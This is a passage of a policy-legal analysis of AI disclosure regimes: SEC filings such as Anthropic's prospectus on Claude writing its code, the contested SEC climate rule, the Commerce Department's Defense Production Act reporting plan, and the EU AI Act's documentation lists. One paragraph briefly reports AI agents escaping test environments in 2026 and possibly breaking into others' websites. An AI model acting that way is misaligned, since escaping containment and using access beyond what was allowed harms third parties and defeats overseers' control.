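The completeness clause may well explain the amendment. Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and leaving that sentence unchanged after deciding that it had met it would have been a clear half-truth. But outside pressure could also explain the amendment. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who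 thought after reading the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Outsiders can't easily learn this from METR's work either, because Anthropic had METR redact much of its evidence, including forecasts for future models. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing exactly what drove the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

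### Would existing rules produce the example filing?

Anthropic's figures are close to those in the example filing, but code is only part of research. A model can write nearly all the code for an experiment that a person designed, and McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

The figures are also hard to interpret. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution" or specify how much of the code is used without human changes. In June, before any public filing, Anthropic had published an essay in which, Fortune (2026) reported, it said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much per quarter as before 2025. An increase from eightfold to 45-fold within a few months could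 mean that output rose sharply, that the company counted differently, or both. The example filing would need a fixed definition to prevent this problem.

No item in Regulation S-K requires a company to disclose the share of its research that its models perform, but several require related information. A developer must describe its business, the main risks of investing in it, and known trends likely to have a material effect on its results. A developer whose models took over most of its research in a year would probably have to discuss the change somewhere in its filings, but it could do so without giving a figure.

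The human-capital item is perhaps the best fit, because managers at an AI company may well track how much work employees hand over to models. But the item concerns a company's people, and it covers only measures that management uses. Under SEC guidance from 2020, a company that publishes a performance metric should define it and explain how it is calculated. SEC staff could cite that guidance in asking Anthropic to define "contribution", but it wouldn't require a developer that had never published a figure to publish one.

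The completeness clauses don't guarantee that a developer will disclose how much of its research its models do. If a developer described its research as the work of its scientists when its models did most of it, Rule 12b-20 could require a correction. But a developer that wrote only that it "uses AI tools extensively in research" would probably have said enough, and under *Macquarie* an investor would struggle to sue over the missing percentage.

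The SEC could try to create the duty by writing a new item. It wouldn't have to limit the item to developers for which the figure was material, since it already requires some details, such as top executives' pay, without asking each company to judge whether they matter. It would still have to show why investors in general needed the information. That would be fairly easy in Anthropic's case, because the company told investors that using Claude to build each new Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development" and strengthening its lead. The argument would be weaker for a conglomerate with a frontier lab among many other businesses.

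The SEC's reporting schedule would suit the example filing because listed companies already file quarterly reports, although President Trump proposed in 2025 that they report only twice a year. Publication would be a bigger problem because the SEC's system exists to inform the market. The SEC sometimes lets companies keep competitive details confidential, but a figure that only officials could see would not help investors.

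### The proposal to govern AI through the SEC

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to treat AI disclosure as it treated cybersecurity disclosure. The SEC would first issue guidance on how existing items apply to AI, then add an AI-incident item to Form 8-K and a section on AI strategy, oversight and risk to the annual report. It would also prosecute misleading claims about AI. Because the disclosure duties would depend on the consequences of using AI rather than on a computing threshold like the one in the state laws, they would also cover a bank whose model mispriced loans.

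Their evidence that companies disclose too little comes from 7,856 reports on Form 8-K that mentioned AI between November 2022 and September 2025. Most dealt with business deals and financial results, and safety rarely came up. Of the reports a language model could read, it classified about two-thirds as positive in tone. The reports show what companies choose to announce, but not how many material incidents they concealed, because nobody has a list of those incidents.

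The plan's main weakness as safety regulation is that investors and the public can lose very different amounts from the same event. The state laws treat damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic. At the top of its price range, Anthropic was worth about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Even if Anthropic had to pay for all of the damage, $1 billion would be about 0.1% of its value.

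Materiality depends on more than arithmetic, and a deadly accident could bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that any safety controversy could be "significantly damaging to our business" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). A real catastrophe would therefore almost certainly be material. A near miss may not be, because it may cost the company nothing, even if a safety regulator could learn a great deal from it.

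The AI agents that escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 show how this could happen. The cyber rule covers unauthorized events that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If an agent broke into somebody else's website, the victim might have to report it, but the developer might not. The new item that Strauss and colleagues propose wouldn't necessarily help, since it would apply only if there was a meaningful effect on the developer's own operations, customers, compliance or results.

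Investors may even welcome disclosures that would worry a safety regulator. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Anthropic presented research automation as a competitive advantage while warning that its capabilities might advance faster than its safety work. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played down the danger to sound like a normal business and made automating its own research the core of its plan. The filing's long section on risk makes it debatable whether the company played down the danger, but the commercial incentive to automate research is clear, and investors who reward faster automation won't necessarily punish a company for disclosing it.

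A securities filing must answer the SEC's items and include whatever else is necessary to keep those answers from misleading investors. An AI company can comply without publishing its test results or the evidence behind its safety claims. Lansing therefore overstated the duty in saying that Anthropic is legally bound to tell the whole truth in a filing.

Many developers don't owe periodic reports. A company generally has to start filing them when it sells shares in a registered public offering, lists on an exchange, or has enough shareholders. In 2012 Congress raised the shareholder threshold from 500 to either 2,000 in total or 500 who aren't accredited investors, a category based largely on wealth and income. It also stopped counting employees who received their shares as pay. An investment vehicle can count as one holder even if hundreds of people put money into it.

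When Strauss and colleagues wrote their proposal, this gap covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. It narrowed when SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026 and Anthropic followed in November. Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* reports that OpenAI submitted a confidential draft in June. But SpaceX and Anthropic listed because they wanted capital, and a developer with enough private money can still stay out of the system.

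To prevent that, Strauss and colleagues propose counting the people behind investment vehicles, narrowing the exclusion for employees, and limiting how much a company can raise privately, perhaps to $1 billion over its lifetime. Congress would have to change the employee exclusion and the 2,000-holder threshold. But the Exchange Act lets the SEC define when shares are "held of record", so it could probably adopt a rule counting the investors behind those vehicles. That would bring more private developers into the reporting system without adding questions to the forms.

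## The SEC climate rule: a broad disclosure power under challenge

In March 2024 the SEC used its general disclosure powers to adopt a rule requiring public companies to report on climate risk. The rule has never taken effect. States and companies sued, a new majority of commissioners stopped defending it, and in May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind it, arguing that the agency never had the power to adopt it. No court has ruled on that argument, which opponents could also use against a federal rule on AI safety disclosures.

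### From the 2022 proposal to the 2024 rule

The SEC published its proposal on 21 March 2022. It would have required companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, any price they put on carbon in their own planning, and the effect of severe weather on their accounts. Many would also have had to report "Scope 3" emissions, which come from suppliers and customers. Supporters wanted figures that investors could compare across companies. Opponents objected to the cost and the volume of immaterial detail, and some argued that the SEC lacked the authority to require the disclosures.

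The commissioners adopted a narrower rule on 6 March 2024, by three votes to two. They dropped Scope 3 and made many of the remaining duties depend on materiality. As the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) summarizes it, the rule would have made companies disclose:

- climate risks with a material effect on the business, and how the company managed them;
- the board's oversight of climate risk, whether or not the risk was material;
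- material climate targets and internal carbon prices;
- losses from severe weather, generally once they reached 1% of pre-tax income;
- for larger companies, emissions from their own operations and from the power they bought, if material.

The SEC estimated that compliance would cost a company an average of about $197,000 to $739,000 a year over the first ten years. It based its authority mainly on the provisions it had used for the cybersecurity rule, including the words in section 7 of the Securities Act about "the public interest" and "the protection of investors".

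### Two and a half years on hold

Opponents began suing on the day of the vote. The Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council sued the following week because they thought the rule too weak. On 21 March 2024 a judicial panel sent all the cases to the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, where they became *Iowa v. SEC*. The SEC suspended the rule on 4 April, pending the outcome of the litigation.

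After President Trump returned to office, the commissioners voted on 27 March 2025 to stop defending the rule, which left a group of states to defend it. *Consolidated challenges to climate disclosure rules held in abeyance* (Hoffman, 2025) reports that the court put the case on hold in April and asked the SEC for its plans. In July the SEC replied that it didn't intend to reconsider the rule and wanted the court to decide the case. A ruling that the SEC lacked authority would have spared it from having to repeal the rule and limited what later commissioners could do. In September the court declined to decide the case, holding that the SEC had the "responsibility to determine" whether to rescind, change or defend its own rule.

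The SEC told the court on 7 May 2026 that it would reconsider the rule after all. The next day the challengers asked the court to accept this as a concession and strike down the rule. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Iowa v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, the states replied that the court didn't have to act "based on SEC's say-so", and the court denied the request on 21 May.

The SEC then proposed rescinding the rule on 29 May, and the proposal drew more than 19,000 comments, most of them form letters. Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026) reports that on 31 August the SEC told the court it was still reviewing them. The suspension remains in force until the SEC adopts a final decision. No judge has found fault with the rule, which took two years to write, but because of the suspension no company has filed under it.

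### What "public interest" covers

The SEC has now adopted the challengers' main argument. It begins with the *NAACP* case, which ties "public interest" to a statute's purposes. The securities laws protect investors and keep markets fair, so, they argue, "public interest" can't support a disclosure requirement whose real aim is climate policy.

The rescission proposal goes further, arguing that every item Congress listed concerns a company's "business or financial characteristics" and that anything the SEC adds must be comparable. It cites section 12 of the Exchange Act, which lets the SEC substitute information "of comparable character" when an item doesn't suit a class of companies. It also argues that investor demand is not enough, since some investors might want information on virtually any subject.

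The case for the rule rests on the statute's words and decades of practice. In 2024 the SEC said it had required environmental disclosures for fifty years. Dewey (2026), in *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule*, lists requirements the SEC has added: risk factors in the 1960s, environmental risks in the 1970s, management's discussion of results in the 1980s, and executive stock compensation in the 1990s. Dewey argues that none of these has a direct counterpart in Schedule A, and that the phrase "such other information" in section 7 is an open-ended grant of authority.

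Part of this history supports a broad disclosure power less than it seems to. Schedule A already required companies to disclose the pay of directors and officers, so requiring disclosure of stock compensation was a modest extension. The SEC adopted its environmental rules in the 1970s after another statute, the National Environmental Policy Act, required federal agencies to consider the environment. The rules required companies to report only the material effects of complying with environmental law. In 1975 the SEC also said that it generally couldn't require disclosure for "the sole purpose of promoting social goals" unrelated to the securities laws.

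But that statement doesn't settle the dispute either, because in 2024 the SEC said it was serving investors. The proposal is weakest where it applies the comparability test to section 7. The phrase "of comparable character" is in a different statute, and the SEC concedes that section 7, unlike section 12, lets it add to the list. The challengers have a better case on annual reports, which come under sections 12 and 13.

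The narrow reading would put other rules at risk. The proposal criticizes the climate rule for singling out one category of risk and pressing companies to build systems to manage it. The cybersecurity rule also singles out one category of risk and requires companies to disclose who oversees it.

A securities rule requiring the example filing would have a reasonable chance even on the narrow reading, because it would concern how an AI company runs its business. But the SEC also objects to internal metrics that companies "may not track or use for business purposes", and that objection could count against the rule if developers don't already measure the figure.

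### How much power Congress can hand over

If "public interest" had no limits, section 7 might be unconstitutional. Only Congress can make federal law, so when it gives an agency discretion, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Courts apply this test by asking whether the statute makes clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. The Supreme Court has struck down a statute under this nondelegation doctrine only twice, both times in 1935, according to a comment in the Harvard Law Review, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

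The latest challenge concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into it at a rate the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets every quarter. An advocacy group, Consumers' Research, objected that Congress had not capped the payments. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the challenge in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Justice Kagan wrote for a majority of six that the statute allowed the FCC to raise only what was "sufficient", and to subsidize only services that were essential, affordable and already widely used.

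That statute lists six principles for the FCC to follow, and a catch-all clause also lets the agency add others that are "necessary and appropriate" to protect the public interest and "consistent with" the rest of the statute. The challengers argued that the FCC could use this clause to rewrite its own authority. Kagan answered that an added principle couldn't override the listed ones or change who receives the money.

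A clause that let a federal agency require further information about catastrophic AI risk, consistent with the statute's stated purposes, would probably pass this test easily. Congress needs to give an agency more guidance when its decisions could affect the whole economy than when they cover a narrow technical matter, and a reporting duty for a handful of developers is much closer to the narrow case.

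The SEC cites the same opinion for its claim that new disclosures must be "channel[ed]" by the listed items and comparable to them. This stretches the opinion. Kagan wrote that the FCC's added principles would "further channel the FCC's discretion", and she tested them for consistency with the statute. A new disclosure can be consistent with the listed items without being comparable to any of them.

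Another passage bears on New York's section 1429. Under the statute, the FCC "shall consider" whether a service meets certain criteria, and the dissenters thought this left the agency free to depart from the criteria. Kagan replied that the statute, "read sensibly", requires the FCC to do more than "muse" on them. New York's office could cite this as an example of a court giving "consider" real force, but the support is limited because Kagan was reading a duty that restrained an agency, while the office would be claiming a power.

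### When a power must be explicit

A statute can satisfy the nondelegation test and still not be clear enough to authorize what an agency wants to do. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it makes a decision of "vast economic and political significance". The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency could choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and it claimed that this power let it shift the country's electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly given the agency that much power. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court relied partly on the doctrine when it struck down President Biden's cancellation of student debt.

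The U.S. Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff decision, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, has made the future of the major questions doctrine harder to judge. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports, and the government had collected more than $200 billion. Six justices held that the law doesn't authorize tariffs, but only three of them, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough.

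The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the major questions doctrine now looks more tenuous. But Reason's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) notes that four opinions embraced it, though in different ways. The three dissenters, who would have upheld the tariffs, had all joined the majority in *West Virginia*. An agency would therefore be unwise to assume that the doctrine has lost majority support.

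In its rescission proposal, the SEC argues that the climate rule raised a major question. It says climate policy is controversial and estimates that rescission would save companies about $4.9 billion a year. It also says that it had never adopted a similar rule and has no expertise in climate science, that Congress had declined to pass climate disclosure bills, and that state law traditionally governs how companies manage themselves.

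Dewey objects that the major questions doctrine is for courts to apply and does not require agencies to guess what judges will do. Dewey adds that, on the SEC's approach, any disclosure about a systemic risk could be a major question. Reporting emissions is also very different from changing how a country generates its power. The SEC answers that such detailed questions would in effect dictate how companies managed climate risk.

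Much depends on how a court describes the power. In the tariff case, the three justices who relied on the doctrine gave weight to the fact that no president had used the emergency law for tariffs in its half century. The SEC has added disclosure items for most of its history, so the climate rule looks ordinary if the power is "requiring disclosure" and unprecedented if it is "regulating climate risk". A federal AI rule would raise the same problem. Requiring a few developers to file a quarterly figure would cost very little, but opponents would emphasize AI's political importance. Their argument would be much stronger against an agency relying on an old, general statute than against one using a new statute that gave it power over AI disclosures.

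### Who decides what the statute means

For forty years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still delegate discretion to an agency, either by telling it to define a term or by using a word like "appropriate". The court then determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency stayed within them and gave sound reasons. Section 7 expressly delegates this kind of discretion. A court would decide for itself whether climate risk can count as "other information" that the SEC may require. If it can, the SEC would have broad discretion to choose the particular disclosures.

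The ruling also denies deference to the SEC's new, narrow reading. Dewey thinks a court might be skeptical of that reading because it departs from the statute's wording and from nearly a century of practice. Under *Loper Bright*, an agency's view deserves more respect if the agency has held it consistently since the statute was new. The SEC changed its position between 2024 and 2026, which makes it harder for either reading to earn that respect.

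### Political checks

The president appoints the SEC's five commissioners, and no more than three can belong to the same party. By September 2026, the commission had three Republicans and two empty seats that Democrats had held, according to The Straits Times' *US SEC proposes to end shareholder vote oversight, a blow to reformers*. Even a united commission has to take public comments and explain why it changed its position before it can repeal a rule. Dewey argues that the SEC hasn't explained why investors' lack of comparable climate data matters less than it did in 2024.

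If the SEC rescinds the rule, its reasons will also affect how the rule could be revived. If it says only that the costs are too high, later commissioners can weigh the costs differently and try again. If it says it never had the authority and a court agrees, only Congress can grant that authority.

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a new federal rule by a joint resolution of disapproval, which needs only a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. A president will rarely sign a resolution cancelling their own administration's rule, so the procedure matters most after a change of administration, when a new Congress can cancel rules issued in the previous Congress's last months.

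Congress has used the Congressional Review Act to overturn an SEC disclosure rule before. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had ordered the SEC to make oil, gas and mining companies report their payments to governments. A federal court threw out the first version of the rule in 2013, and the SEC adopted another in June 2016. Congress passed a resolution disapproving that version, which President Trump signed in February 2017. The SEC adopted the climate rule too early in 2024 for the next Congress to overturn it this way.

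After a disapproval, the agency can't issue a rule in "substantially the same form" unless a new law authorizes it. But Dodd-Frank still required a rule on payments to governments, so the SEC adopted a weaker one in 2020. If an agency had created a reporting duty under a catch-all clause, no law would require it to write a replacement, and a single disapproval could end the duty permanently.

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. The agency normally publishes two notices, the first open for comment for 60 days and the second for 30, and has to justify the burden of answering. Approval lasts up to three years. A company can't be penalized for ignoring a form that lacks a valid approval number.

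A federal AI questionnaire could still need review even though fewer than ten companies may count as large frontier developers. The budget office's regulations treat a reporting duty in a generally applicable rule as reaching at least ten people, however few it actually covers. An agency might avoid review by writing to a few named developers individually, although the regulations presume that questions to most of an industry reach ten or more.

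Because the SEC is an independent commission, its commissioners can override a refusal under this Act by majority vote, which an ordinary department like Commerce can't do. The White House separately reviews the substance of important rules, and Trump extended that review to independent agencies by executive order in 2025. The SEC submitted its rescission of the climate rule for that review before publishing it.

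### Which limits apply to a state office

These doctrines and procedures would all apply to a federal AI disclosure rule, but none of them governs New York's office when it acts under the RAISE Act. The nondelegation doctrine comes from the part of the US Constitution that gives legislative power to Congress, and each state divides power among its own branches. The major questions doctrine is a way of reading Acts of Congress, and in *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court interpreted the federal Administrative Procedure Act.

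| Limit | Federal AI disclosure rule | Nearest equivalent for New York's office |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible principle | Applies, but a clear purpose and boundaries normally satisfy it | The state constitution and *Boreali* |
| Major questions | Applies; most dangerous for a rule under an old, general statute | *Boreali*, which also considers policy choices, failed bills and expertise |
| *Loper Bright* | Applies; the court decides how far the delegation extends | State courts' own rules on interpreting statutes |
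| Congressional disapproval | Applies to each new rule | The state legislature can pass a new statute |
| Paperwork Reduction Act | Applies to most standard questionnaires | The comment and cost requirements of SAPA |

The difference also affects where a developer can sue. Federal courts generally can't order state officials to obey state law, so a developer that thought the office had exceeded the RAISE Act would normally have to sue in a New York state court. But it could bring a claim under the US Constitution in federal court, as opponents of California's climate disclosure laws did. On 9 November 2026 a federal appeals court found parts of those laws likely unconstitutional on free-speech grounds (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026), even though the state legislature had written the main duties into statute.

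## The 2024 plan to make AI developers report to the Commerce Department

More than a year before California passed SB 53, the federal government under President Biden was collecting safety information from AI developers using a general power in the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to get industry to supply what the military needed. Officials used its information power to conduct a compulsory survey of AI companies in January 2024. That September, they proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, which never took effect.

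### Section 705

The DPA's main powers concern production. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the President make companies put certain government contracts ahead of other work, and Title III pays for more production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Section 705 lets officials find out what industry can make, which they need to know before they use either power.

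The U.S. Code reproduces the section under the title *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The section lets the President "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" obtain information from any person, require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", for enforcing or administering the DPA. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes gathering information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defense.

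This is broader than a catch-all clause because it doesn't supplement a list. But unlike New York's clauses, it sets two conditions that must be met before an inquiry begins. A "competent authority" must define the inquiry's scope and purpose, and the government must be sure that no federal agency already has adequate data.

Anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but the prison term might deter an executive. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance.

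The confidentiality rule would work well for the example filing. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose what it submitted unless the President determines that withholding it would harm national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. The rule covers all "information obtained under this section", so an answer to a new question gets the same protection as any other. In New York, a new filing would be exempt from public-records disclosure only if it fit one of the kinds of report that the exemption names.

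### The order and the first survey

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or that had shown they intended to. These were large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" on their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. Anyone with a large enough computer cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

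The department already had the authority it needed. An earlier executive order had delegated the President's section 705 power to Commerce, which had passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS had been using it to survey industries that matter to the military.

On 26 January 2024, less than three months after the order, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. BIS's later proposal in the Federal Register refers to "companies that completed the survey", so at least some developers gave the government information. The proposal doesn't name them or describe their answers.

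BIS could run a survey quickly because section 705 doesn't require a regulation. But the survey reached only companies BIS already knew about and covered their activities at only one point in time. The rule BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 would have required developers to notify BIS themselves every quarter.

### A year under the proposed rule

Training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure that the state laws now use, would have triggered the duty. So would acquiring or building a cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second for AI training, with its machines linked at more than 300 gigabits a second. Planning to do either within the next six months would also have triggered it. BIS left models trained mainly on biological data, which had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, for a separate survey. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry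 and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using computing thresholds at all.

If the rule had been in force in 2025, a developer planning to start a training run of that size in August would have had to email BIS by 15 April, because the April notice covered plans up to mid-October. BIS would then have sent questions, which the developer would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to resubmit its answers if they were incomplete, and seven days to reply if BIS asked for clarification. The other notices were due in mid-July, mid-October and mid-January. A developer that stopped training large models would still have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

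BIS thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

### How BIS could have added questions

The first notice only told BIS that something was happening. The substance would have come in the answers to its questions, which had to cover four topics:

- training and development activities, ongoing or planned, and how the company protected them;
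- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behavior, and what the company did about them;
- "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or activities or risks that raised national security concerns.

The fourth topic is a catch-all clause that BIS may have added. The proposal attributes all four topics to Biden's order, but its summary of the order puts "and" before the third topic, as if the list ended there, and a later sentence mentions only "obligations 1–3".

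The rule would also have let BIS ask about other subjects, because its questions "must address, but may not be limited to" the four topics. The seven-day follow-up was narrower and covered only questions that clarified an earlier answer.

BIS could have required the example filing without using either phrase, because the share of AI research that a developer's models perform falls under the first topic, how the developer develops models. The schedule would also have worked, because a company that trained large models continuously would have received questions every quarter.

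BIS would have sent its questions privately to each company, so it could have added a question without outsiders knowing, or asked it of only some developers. Foreign agents, by contrast, all answer the same public form, and changing it requires public notice. BIS also planned to rely on a paperwork approval it already held for industrial surveys, so it wouldn't have needed a new one from the White House budget office. That approval covers subjects such as employment, supply chains and research spending, with "a few non-standard questions" in some surveys. A developer could have objected that a questionnaire mostly about safety went well beyond the approval.

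The clause had a weaker legal basis than the foreign-agent clause, which Congress wrote into a statute. BIS would have put this clause in its own regulation, and an agency can't expand its powers by regulation. However broadly BIS worded the rule, it could lawfully have asked only questions that helped it administer the DPA.

### Does a production law cover AI safety?

A developer that refused to answer would probably have first argued that the questions went beyond section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which exists to support the rest of the act. The act is about getting industry to produce things, while Biden's order was about the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons reveals little about whether American companies can supply the military.

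The developer could have added that studies normally end. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Pentagon launched a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on what was holding back 3D printing in the defense industry, according to Newsroom America. The AI rule had no end date and no single question to resolve, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to define an inquiry's scope and purpose first. Opponents could also have invoked the major questions doctrine, as opponents of the climate rule did.

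Grabow (2026) criticizes the DPA more generally in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute. Grabow argues that administrations of both parties have turned it into a general tool for intervening in the economy, under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

In its proposal, BIS tied each kind of information to the defense industry. Manufacturers already use AI in aircraft, missile launchers, signals intelligence and cybersecurity software, so BIS said the government needed to know who was developing the most capable models and whether it should support more development. The government needed test results because an unreliable model could cause deadly accidents in military use, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the military depended on. It needed to know about dangerous capabilities because adversaries might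 use them, and the defense industry might need investment to counter them. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* (2024) also describes the rule's aims as national security and a competitive defense industry.

Most of this argument is persuasive. A military buyer cares whether a product works and whether someone can sabotage it. The step from dangerous capabilities to investment is the weakest, because almost any threat could justify some investment, and by the same reasoning BIS could survey nearly every industry about nearly every danger. But the DPA's definition of national defense supports this step, since it also covers homeland security and critical infrastructure protection.

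The objection to permanent reporting is weaker than it looks. Section 705 separately lets the President "require such reports and the keeping of such records", and it describes industry studies only as something the power "includes". A court would have had to decide how far the power extends, but the words "in his discretion" would have given the government considerable freedom in using it. No one litigated the question, so it is still open.

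The figure in the example filing would have been one of the easier ones for the Commerce Department to justify requesting. In New York, a developer's best argument against disclosing it is that it measures productivity and is only remotely connected to catastrophic risk. Under the Defense Production Act, productivity is a good reason to ask, because a developer whose models do much of its research may be able to build new models faster, which is a matter of industrial capacity.

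### Revocation

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, when the reporting rule was still only a proposal. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the order "now-repealed". AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a database entry based on a copy from that November, lists the rule as not finalized, and the tracker page for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposal of the same title (2024) shows no final rule. BIS doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal, but no developer ever owed a quarterly report under it. The plan's only known filings are the survey answers from 2024.

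Revoking Biden's order removed the instruction to collect the information but left the power to do so, which came from Section 705 and the older delegation to Commerce. BIS could in principle have finished the rule, or could send another survey. But Congress had never required AI developers to report, so BIS didn't have to do either, and a reporting duty that rests only on a general power can end as soon as a new president loses interest in it.

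### The DPA at the end of 2026

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950, as well as a lapse in October and November 2025. Three short extensions have followed:

| Extension | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

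The first two dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) and its February 2026 update. The third comes from a spending bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Section 705 is therefore in force in early December 2026, days before the next deadline. Government funding and several other programs also expire that day, and The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes another temporary extension as one of the likelier outcomes.

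The information power might not end immediately if the DPA lapses. Section 705 isn't among the few sections exempt from the expiry date, but its text lets the President use it while the DPA is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". That phrase would be pointless if the power ended with the rest of the Act. The two-year extension probably wouldn't support a new AI reporting program, though, because the information must still help to enforce or administer the DPA, and little of the Act would be left to administer after a lapse.

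In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for H.R. 7688, a bill that would extend the DPA to 2031. The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000 and set up a subcommittee to study how AI and other emerging technologies affect national defense. It would also stop the President from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, but this would hardly affect requests for information about AI models.

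The current administration has used the DPA often, but the recent uses described by the Congressional Research Service concern minerals and energy, not AI reporting. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that Trump also invoked it in June 2026 to help companies and the government cooperate on producing munitions. For frontier AI, the White House has turned to voluntary commitments from the companies. This doesn't rule out a confidential survey of AI developers, since section 705 doesn't require the government to announce one.

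## The European Union: changing the documentation list by delegated act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists the documentation that AI companies must keep and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the list by delegated act. A delegated act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under a power in EU legislation. The European Parliament and the Council of national ministers, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, can each block one. BIS, by contrast, tried to build its AI reporting system on a general power over industry. The Commission's power to "amend" the list is also much clearer than the power in New York's section 1429 to "consider" new requirements.

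### What the Act already requires

The duties apply to providers, the companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models directly.

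The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out the first four duties below. The last row summarizes Article 55, which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*.

| Duty | Who receives the information |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation with at least the items in Annex XI | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Document the model for businesses that build on it, with at least the items in Annex XII | Those businesses |
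| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | The Act names no recipient |
| Summarize the training data on the AI Office's template | The public |
| For systemic risk only: test the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities receive the incident reports |

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

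Annex XI covers how the provider designed and trained the model, the data and computing power it used, and the energy the model consumed. For models with systemic risk, the provider must also describe its evaluations and adversarial tests. The European Commission's *Annex XII*, the list for other businesses, is more practical and includes the model's intended tasks, its licence and the maximum size of its inputs.

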